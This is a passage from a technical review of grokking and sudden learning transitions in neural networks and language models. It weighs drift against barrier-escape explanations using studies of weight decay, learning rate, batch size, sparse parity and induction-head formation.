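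The law's prediction was close when Truong and colleagues varied weight decay. As λ fell from 1 to 0.1, the total time to generalize rose sixfold, from 2,100 to 12,700 steps, but the delay after memorization rose about twelvefold, from roughly 990 to 12,100 steps. The law predicts a tenfold increase in the delay. At λ = 0.01, no network generalized within 15,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues treat this as a regime without grokking. But the law predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps there, so the runs were too short to rule out grokking.

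These results fit activated escape poorly. By the earlier estimate for Adam, the effective temperature on a settled plateau should be proportional to λ. With a fixed barrier, even a ΔE/T of only 0.5 at λ = 1 would rise to 5 at λ = 0.1, and the exponential would lengthen the delay by a further factor of 90. Instead, the product of delay and λ stayed between about 990 and 1,260. Escape could match this only if the barrier shrank almost exactly in proportion to λ.

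The learning rate had a stronger effect than the law predicts. Truong and colleagues lowered η from 0.002 to 0.0001 in four steps, with five seeds at each value:

| Change in η | Predicted increase in time | Measured increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.001 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 0.001 to 0.0005 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 0.0005 to 0.0002 | 2.5 | 6.76 |
| 0.0002 to 0.0001 | 2 | 2.81 |

The total time grew about 119-fold when η fell 20-fold. The last ratio is too low because the average leaves out one of the five networks at η = 0.0001, which had not generalized by step 200,000.

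Escape over a fixed barrier also predicts that the time should grow faster than 1/η, but the measured excess doesn't fit the predicted exponential in 1/η. Between η = 0.0005 and 0.0002, the time grew 2.7 times as much as 1/η scaling predicts. If that growth were exponential in 1/η, halving η to 0.0001 should have produced a further excess of about 5.3 times. The measured excess was 1.4 times, or at least 1.7 if the unfinished run counts as 200,000 steps. Yongzhong Xu's transformers, trained over a wider range of learning rates, stayed much closer to 1/η scaling.

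The test of the norm ratio had mixed results. Truong and colleagues trained 49 networks on seven tables, from p = 53 to p = 127, and found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays. But as the tables grew, the average delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps, a factor of 3.6, while the law predicts a factor of 1.7. Half of a larger table also contains more training examples, which could shorten the delay independently of the norm ratio.

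The norm ratio also does not explain why some seeds are slower than others. Across the ten seeds at the standard settings, the correlation between predicted and measured delays is about 0.02. One network memorized late and with unusually small weights, so its predicted delay was 21% shorter than average. Its measured delay was exactly average, although Truong and colleagues cite this network as support for the law.

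*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, a study of 102 runs by the same research group, treats the delay as the time until the shrinking norm first reaches the threshold. In one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, the squared norm shrank exponentially, but at only 0.24 times the plain-SGD rate of 2ηλ. The ratio was 0.21 in a simpler feedforward network, and 0.37 and 0.18 in two versions of a two-layer transformer.

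The gap between 0.24 here and about 0.7 in the norm-separation experiments is partly due to different fitting methods. Truong and colleagues fitted an exponential plus a constant, which measures how fast the norm approaches a floor. The first-passage analysis fitted a straight line to the logarithm of V, which flattens as V nears the floor and so makes the fitted line less steep.

After calibration on one combination of settings, the first-passage formula predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. Those delays varied by a factor of 41. Runs that differed only in seed had delays about 20% apart, so the formula's accuracy is close to the best possible. This result mainly supports the factor 1/(ηλ), because the ratio of V* to V_mem varied by only about 14% within one architecture and the logarithm therefore hardly changed. In the pooled data, the delay was only weakly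 related to the log norm ratio (R² = 0.08).

### Networks whose norm stays fixed

The first-passage experiments tested whether shrinking the weights causes generalization, which correlations in undisturbed runs can't show. In six runs, either the weight norm was frozen or weight decay was removed at the moment of memorization. None of the six generalized, while all three undisturbed runs did.

The same group later found that a fixed norm delays generalization without preventing it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with full-batch AdamW. When the norm was free to change, the networks generalized at nearly the same norm whatever the size of the training set. For p = 59, this norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 at every training fraction from 30% to 65%. They then rescaled the weights after every step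 to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of this usual value.

The networks generalized at every norm they tried, after a time that grew as

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

Raising the norm by 10% therefore roughly doubled the time. In an attention model without normalization layers, the exponent was about 15, so the same change made the time 4.5 times as long. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect, because training soon returned the norm to its usual path.

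These runs had no minibatch noise to carry a network over a barrier, so the exponential delay is not good evidence of one. The exponential form is also uncertain. The main fit covers ρ from 0.85 to 1.15, where a power law, ρ^7.5, would be almost indistinguishable from an exponential. A power law would also grow more slowly than the exponential at large ρ, as the measured times did beyond ρ ≈ 1.25.

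These results explain how networks can generalize at a consistent norm even though they don't need to reach it. If progress toward the general rule accumulates during the plateau, a network whose norm is 25% above that level makes progress about 6.5 times more slowly. When the norm is free to change, most of the progress then happens after weight decay has brought it close to the usual level. Freezing the norm at its much higher memorizing value could make the delay longer than any practical run, which would account for the six failures.

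The norm probably matters because it sets the scale of the outputs, and Kumar and colleagues found that a larger output scale lengthens the delay. Normalization layers weaken the link between norm and output scale, and Truong, Doan and colleagues found that adding these layers changed the effect. They also acknowledge evidence that the norm isn't always what matters, including Golechha's report of networks that grokked on images and film reviews while their norms increased. Gromov's network and the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with WanD also generalized as their norms grew.

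### Why the exponents disagree

The broadest survey of settings found much weaker effects. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. He used full-batch AdamW and 384 combinations of width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one seed each. A power law fitted to the 297 runs that generalized gave

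$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}\,H^{-0.27}$$

where D is the training fraction and H is the width. Doubling the training fraction cut the time by a factor of four, a larger effect than doubling any other setting had.

| Study | Training | Range of η | Exponent for η | Exponent for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | One-layer transformers, batches of 512 | 0.0001 to 0.002 | −1.6 (total time) | −1.1 (delay) |
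| *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* | One-layer transformers | 0.0001 to 0.002 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Kataria | Two hidden layers, full batch | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.5 (total time) | −0.6 (total time) |
| Drift law | Plain SGD | Any | −1 (delay) | −1 (delay) |

Part of the difference is that Kataria fitted the total time to generalize instead of the delay. Suppose memorization takes 1,000 steps at any weight decay and the delay is 1,000/λ. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 3, the two ends of his range, the total time falls from 11,000 to about 1,330 steps. A power law through those two points has an exponent of −0.62, even though the delay itself scales exactly as 1/λ, as the drift law predicts.

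Leaving out the runs that did not generalize also brings the exponents closer to zero. Kataria stopped training at 150,000 steps, when 59 runs had not generalized. Fewer than 60% of the runs with λ = 0.1 generalized, compared with nearly all of those with λ = 1 or more. The slowest runs are therefore missing mainly where weight decay is weak, so the average time there is underestimated.

The ranges of η also barely overlap. In the norm-separation experiments, the time scaled as 1/η near η = 0.001 and more steeply below that, while Kataria's runs extend to learning rates so high that 28 runs diverged. A single curve that steepens as η falls could fit both sets of data, but it can't explain the difference between the exponents −1.6 and −1.0, because the same group measured both over the same range with the same type of network. In the clamped-norm study, a tenfold change in η at λ = 3 changed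 the time sevenfold, which gives an exponent of about −0.85.

The exponential law for clamped norms is consistent with these results because it describes how fast a network learns the general rule at a given norm, while the drift law describes how fast the norm falls when it isn't clamped.

### Batch size and the η/λ term

None of these sweeps varied the batch size, so they can't separate smaller steps from weaker noise. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, did vary it. They trained two-layer networks to compose permutations of five objects and to add modulo 127. For Adam, they derive a delay of

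$$\Delta t \approx \frac{s}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{r_{\text{mem}}}{r_{\text{gen}}} + \frac{c_1}{B\lambda} + \frac{c_2}{\lambda^2}$$

Here r_mem and r_gen are the weight norms at memorization and generalization without noise, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the task. The leading term is the drift law multiplied by s, the typical gradient size, by which Adam divides each step.

The factor s appears because they add the weight penalty to the loss, so Adam divides the pull of weight decay by s along with the rest of the gradient. Larger batches have less noisy gradients and a smaller s, which strengthens the pull. In their theory s is proportional to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size should halve the leading term of the delay. Activated escape predicts a longer delay for larger batches, because there is less noise to drive the escape. With AdamW, the speedup from larger batches should largely disappear,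 because AdamW applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient.

Luo and colleagues swept learning rate, batch size and weight decay, with ten runs at each setting, and report that the results support the formula. This is some evidence against escape, to the extent that the leading term dominates. However, their theoretical curves contain fitted constants, and the theory holds only for small η and large B, where noise is weak anyway.

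They also find that noise keeps the norm from shrinking all the way. The squared norm at generalization contains a term proportional to η/λ, which has a simple origin. If each of d weights takes a random step of about η, V grows by η²d per step while weight decay removes 2ηλV. The two balance at

$$V = \frac{\eta d}{2\lambda}$$

A transformer with 220,000 weights, η = 0.001 and λ = 1 has a floor of about 110, well below the norms at which such networks memorize. With η = 0.03 and λ = 0.1, the floor would be 33,000, higher than the squared norm of any memorizing network in the norm-separation experiments. Large steps therefore speed up the shrinking but stop it at a higher norm. If Adam's steps become erratic at high learning rates even in full-batch training, this could help explain Kataria's weak exponent for η.

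Noise can also change the norm at which the plateau begins. In the theory, the squared norm at memorization first falls and then rises as η/B increases, and Luo and colleagues observed this U-shape when they varied η. Changing the batch size could therefore change the delay by changing the starting norm. Sclocchi and Wyart's results for a perceptron also suggest this.

### Adding noise and changing the optimizer

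Power and colleagues found that added noise helped generalization, and Chan and colleagues found that larger Gaussian noise shortened the delay. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, argue that such noise alone is not enough. They trained networks on modular addition with plain SGD and added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, a form of Langevin dynamics. After a million steps, none had generalized fully. Test accuracy at the best noise level reached between 60% and 80%, which was higher than without noise.

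The paper concludes that grokking requires Adam's rescaling, which it says steers noise into useful directions. The experiment can't establish this, because the AdamW runs used the full training set at every step and so had no sampling noise. The comparison therefore changed both the optimizer and the noise. Running AdamW with added noise, and equally well-tuned SGD without it, would separate the two effects.

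The choice of tasks is also a problem. They planned the noise experiment for p = 23 and p = 67, but in their own AdamW runs, networks stagnated at p = 23 and generalized with no delay at p = 67. The experiment therefore tests whether noisy SGD can learn the task rather than whether noise can end a plateau. Constant noise may also disrupt a solution that needs precise weights. Switching the noise off at the end of training could test this. Langevin training did produce a grokking-like delay in Rubin and colleagues' experiment with 600 examples.

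Acharya and Dhakal explain the delay by the sharpness of the generalizing solution. Adam can settle in a region of curvature k only if

$$k < \frac{2(\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)}{\eta}$$

where v is the running average of squared gradients and ε is a small constant. At p = 41, the curvature of the generalizing solution was 721 times the initial limit, so they propose that the network has to wait until v grows. But halving η doubles the limit and should let the network settle sooner. In the learning-rate sweeps above, smaller steps lengthened the delay, although those experiments used other networks and smaller steps slow all movement.

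The claim that plain SGD doesn't grok also depends on particular settings. Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and all five networks failed. Weight decay shrank their weights almost to zero before they had memorized anything, so they never reached a plateau. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used SGD with momentum and a weight decay of 0.002 or less. Most of their two-layer networks grokked, even with full-batch training and no added noise.

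### How much delays vary between seeds

For a single barrier, the standard deviation of the delay should be about as large as its mean. Several of these studies trained repeated runs with the same settings:

| Training | Runs that generalized | Mean delay in steps | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: addition modulo 127, batches of 100 | 10 of 10 | 7,145 | 4% |
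| Luo and colleagues: permutations, batches of 100 | 10 of 10 | 12,471 | 9% |
| Truong and colleagues: transformer, batches of 512 | 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 19% |
| Manir and Rupa: four-layer network, full batch | 5 of 5 | 45,600 | 12% |
| Manir and Rupa: transformer, full batch | 5 of 5 | 50,800 | 44% |
| Manir and Rupa: two-layer network, full batch | 4 of 5 | 72,000 | 119% |

The delay varied far too little between minibatch runs to be explained by a wait to cross a single barrier. Such a wait would be exponentially distributed, so its mean would equal its standard deviation. The standard deviation in the first row is 269 steps, so a wait of this kind could account for only about 4% of that delay. Escape through many independent droplets could still produce a narrow spread.

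Delays varied most in training without sampling noise. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer networks this way, using the same training set and changing only the random seed. Four generalized after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized by step 400,000. Differences in starting weights alone can produce a spread as large as the mean, which makes the wide spread in Opus and Lu's runs weaker evidence for escape.

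Kataria repeated ten of his settings with five seeds each and found a median spread of 8% in the total time. He also fitted a Weibull distribution to all 356 completed runs and got a shape parameter of 1.4. This is close to 1, the value for random escape, where the chance of generalizing is constant at each step. However, the parameter mostly reflects how poorly the formula fits across settings, because a value of 1.4 implies a spread of about 72% between runs with the same settings, much more than the repeated seeds showed.

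No group of repeated runs in the table is large enough to show the shape of the distribution. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a spread of 4% from one of 100%, but not to distinguish an exponential tail from a few unlucky starts.

### Varying step size and noise separately

A decisive experiment would vary η and B separately on one standard task, such as addition modulo 97 with a fixed training fraction, using many seeds. Batch sizes would range from 32 to the full training set, learning rates would span a factor of at least 30, and every run would have to continue until it generalized. Batch size also affects how a network memorizes, so the runs at each setting should start from the same memorizing networks, with about fifty copies of each. If the delay comes from drift, the number of steps to generalization should be the same at every batch size. If it comes from escape over a fixed barrier,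 that number should grow exponentially with B.

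## Sudden learning without memorization: sparse parity and language models

Grokking experiments go through a fixed training set many times. Language models mostly train on fresh text, but their abilities can also jump after a long plateau. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) distinguishes these jumps from grokking because training and validation performance improve suddenly at the same time. During the plateau, the network has not memorized the training data, and has usually learned either nothing useful or only an easy part of the task.

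Activated escape is in one respect more plausible here than in grokking, because minibatch noise stays strong until the jump. On a memorization plateau, the network fits every example, so the noise nearly vanishes. On fresh data, large errors sustain the noise, which could in principle move the network out of a local minimum.

### Sparse parity as a search problem

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task that seems to require luck. Each input is a random string of n bits, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k particular bits, which the network has to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A near miss gives no hint, because even the product of a triple with two of the right bits matches the correct answer exactly half the time.

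Every training step used a new random batch. In most networks the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero, as if SGD had been trying combinations at random until it found the right one. A search that tried one random triple per step would take 19,600 steps on average, but one run in a hundred would succeed within 197 steps.

Barak and colleagues recorded convergence times over a million trials and found no such lucky runs. Some trials took much longer than the median, but none took significantly less. This doesn't exclude escape over a barrier, because a network might first need time to settle into a metastable state. Escape is harder to reconcile with their next test, in which they trained the same starting network several times with different random batches and found similar convergence times. Waiting for a chance fluctuation would have spread the times widely.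 Most of the variation between runs therefore came from the starting weights.

The effect of batch size also gives little support to the escape explanation. At every batch size from 1 to 1,024, most architectures learned the task in at least a fifth of trials at some learning rate. The narrowest networks and the transformer needed batches of at least 16 to learn it this reliably, so less noise helped them. But because Barak and colleagues looked for any learning rate that worked, these results do not show how the delay depends on B/η.

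### A small signal from the first step

SGD can find the right bits without luck because the average gradient favours them from the start. Consider a single neuron that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. All its weights start at 1, and the loss rewards agreement with the correct answer y. The average push on weight i is then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(x_1+\dots+x_n>0)\,\big]$$

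where the last factor is 1 if most of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The majority of the bits is more strongly correlated with the shorter product, so the relevant weights get a larger push.

With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the push is about 0.0011 on a relevant weight and 0.00007 on an irrelevant one. The gradient from a single example has a random error of about 0.7, so a small batch is not enough to detect the difference. As gradients are summed over more examples, the total push grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the total random error grows as its square root. For a relevant weight, the two are equal after about 380,000 examples.

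Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn parity from this signal if the batch size is of order nᵏ. They have no such proof for small batches in ordinary networks, but they could solve an idealized network exactly. It divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each group. Under the exact average gradient, the irrelevant weights do not move. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight v follows

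$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{\,k-1}$$

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. With 10,000 bits in each group, the irrelevant weights mask the effect of the relevant one until v is about 35. The error is therefore still 49% after 97% of the time needed to bring it to zero. This is deterministic drift, and the change looks sudden because v grows faster as it gets larger.

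In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while the error stayed flat, and it behaved differently in a network trained on noise. The same task also produced grokking when they used a small fixed training set and weight decay. Similar hidden growth may therefore also contribute to some grokking delays.

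### Attention as the slow part

Transformers show similar hidden progress. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. They used a fresh batch of 256 lists at every step and no weight decay. Attention determines which earlier positions the network draws on. The share of attention on the right positions rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed.

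Interventions showed that the delay came mainly from learning where to attend. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. Starting with already trained attention weights removed the plateau, but starting with the other layers already trained did not.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bottleneck in a sparse parity task, where each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The loss fell in separate steps, and the step they examined closely came from learning a single output bit. When they biased attention toward the correct inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

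Noise can also lengthen a plateau. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that smaller batches made a plateau last 23 times as many steps, or 1.8 times as long when measured by the amount of data processed. Raising the learning rate at a fixed batch size also lengthened it, by a factor of 3.6. The paper concludes that the network was not crossing a barrier, since noise should have helped it do so. Drift alone doesn't explain the result either, because larger steps should have shortened the plateau.

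*Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020), a theoretical paper, describes a plateau that exists only because of noise. In its model, the escape time is shortest at an intermediate noise strength. A sweep over a narrow range of noise strengths could therefore show escape getting either faster or slower as noise increases.

### When induction heads form

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. After "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", for example, it makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form in a short window early in training, when models also become better at using earlier text. The window did not coincide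 with any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later held chosen activations fixed during training and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 parameters, three of which form the induction head. Training only those three gave nearly the same sudden drop in loss. If each part is useful only once the others exist, their growth should accelerate, much as v's does in the parity network.

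Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how the timing depends on batch size. They trained small GPT-2 models on web text, added existing models with up to 7 billion parameters, and fitted the number of steps U before induction heads form:

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

B is the number of text passages in a batch, and C is the length of each passage in tokens (words or pieces of words). With 1,024-token passages, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 and 780 for batches of 512. Model size had no significant effect.

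If the transition were an escape over a fixed barrier, the wait would grow with batch size. By the earlier estimate for Adam, ΔE/T grows as √B, so if it were 1 at a batch size of 4, it would be about 11 at 512. The wait would then grow by a factor of roughly 30,000, whereas in the fitted formula it shrinks by a factor of six.

Drift under Adam fits better because it predicts two cases. When noise dominates the gradient, the steady part of each step grows as the square root of the batch size B, so the number of steps should fall as B^(−0.5). Once the batch is large enough to suppress the noise, batch size should stop affecting the number of steps. The fitted exponent of −0.37 lies between these cases, and Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing changed little beyond a batch size of 128. This explanation assumes they used Adam or a similar optimizer, as is usual in language-model training.

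### Breakthroughs that depend on the seed

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds and found little variation in timing. The timing of more specific abilities varies much more. Baherwani and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seeds come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which found training largely stable across them, with some exceptions.

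On a task that required repeating an earlier number sequence, the correct answer became the model's top choice at widely different training steps. All models with 160 million or more parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models tended to learn it earlier.

To find what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after each jump into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the new ability, so the rest of the network was already nearly able to support it. This locates the bottleneck but doesn't explain when the jump happens. Random escape could produce the scatter in timing, but so could differences in starting weights, as in sparse parity. The Pythia runs can't separate these two explanations because they differ in the order of their training data as well as their starting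 weights.

The training data can affect the length of a plateau more than the random seed does. In the copying task of *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), raising one statistic of the training documents from 3 to 16 shortened the average plateau from about 5,500 steps to 400 for one seed, and from 6,100 to 400 for another.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared final performance across many random seeds. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, successes and failures. The clusters remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy, so they were not caused by all-or-nothing scoring. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped.

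A first-order transition would produce two clusters near its boundary. Bi and colleagues looked for them in modular addition but did not find them. Zhao and colleagues, however, compared runs after a fixed amount of training. If each network improves quickly but at a different time, stopping them all partway through would also produce two clusters. Longer runs would show whether the failed networks were stuck or only needed more training.

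Such jumps do not always appear in the overall loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss into contributions from different directions of weight change, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. They found many breakthroughs that averaging the loss had smoothed out.

### Phase-transition claims about language models

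Researchers often use "phase transition" loosely for these changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for any qualitative shift, without assuming the shift is discontinuous. Two other papers make stronger claims.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They generated text during training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the corpus. Between epochs 230 and 250, several measures changed together in all five seeds. For example, the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters toward 2.5.

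Hong and Hong's main diagnostic compares word counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the dispersion D, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. A Poisson distribution has D = 1. During training, D for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while D for incorrect words rose toward 1. They interpret this reversal as a sign of hidden order.

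But the same reversal occurs without any hidden order. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A window can't contain more than 21 correct words, so the counts follow a binomial distribution with mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). This gives

$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1-p, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = p$$

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The other main statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Poisson distribution, also depends only on p in this case. The agreement between these measures is therefore weak evidence for a transition, because a rising share of correct words can change all of them.

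Hong and Hong also found that the variety of incorrect words peaked around step 250, and they compare this to crossing a barrier. A simpler explanation is that the model had started to write longer strings before it could spell longer words. There are 17,576 three-letter strings and only 26 one-letter ones, so longer strings allow many more distinct errors. The training loss was smooth, and the timing was similar across the five seeds, whereas waiting times at a single barrier would vary more. The results establish a fairly sharp change in the generated text, but Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling and the order of the transition to future work.

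Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how distinguishable documents are in a model's hidden layers and how many directions the words within each document vary along. They plotted these two measures against each other and found that the deeper layers of eight trained models all fell in one region, which they call the working phase. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of measurements in this region jumped from almost zero to a large majority between training steps 256 and 512.

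They interpret the jump as a phase transition, but it comes from a single training run with no checkpoint between those steps. They also defined the region by where trained models end up, so a successful run is likely to enter it at some point. Smooth movement across the region's boundary could produce the same jump in the share. Pythia trains on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, and with those values the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads form around step 390. The jump may therefore reflect the formation of induction heads, though the interval between checkpoints is too wide to establish this.

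A transition can have textbook critical exponents without being a property of the model. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports a sharp transition when a language model's output repeatedly becomes its next input. Its exponents matched those of directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads or dies out. But the transition disappeared under a different feedback rule with the same model, so it was a property of the measuring procedure.

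### Tests still missing at this scale

Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size in real language-model training, but their formula doesn't include the learning rate, so the dependence on η/B remains untested. Sparse parity has a million trials, but the language-model studies have three to ten seeds per setting, too few to establish that waiting times have an exponential tail. Training many copies of one Pythia checkpoint from just before a breakthrough, each with a different data order, would separate the effect of minibatch noise from that of the starting weights.

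None of these studies tests for hysteresis, although Aoyama and colleagues found a boundary where it could be tested. They trained models on artificial text and varied how reliably a repeated word was followed by the same word as before. When 10% of positions offered an opportunity to copy, induction heads formed if the reliability was 30% or more, but not at 10% or 20%. Every model started from random weights. A test for hysteresis would instead start with a model that already has induction heads and continue training it on text with 20% reliability. If the model kept them even after long training, its final state would depend on its history.
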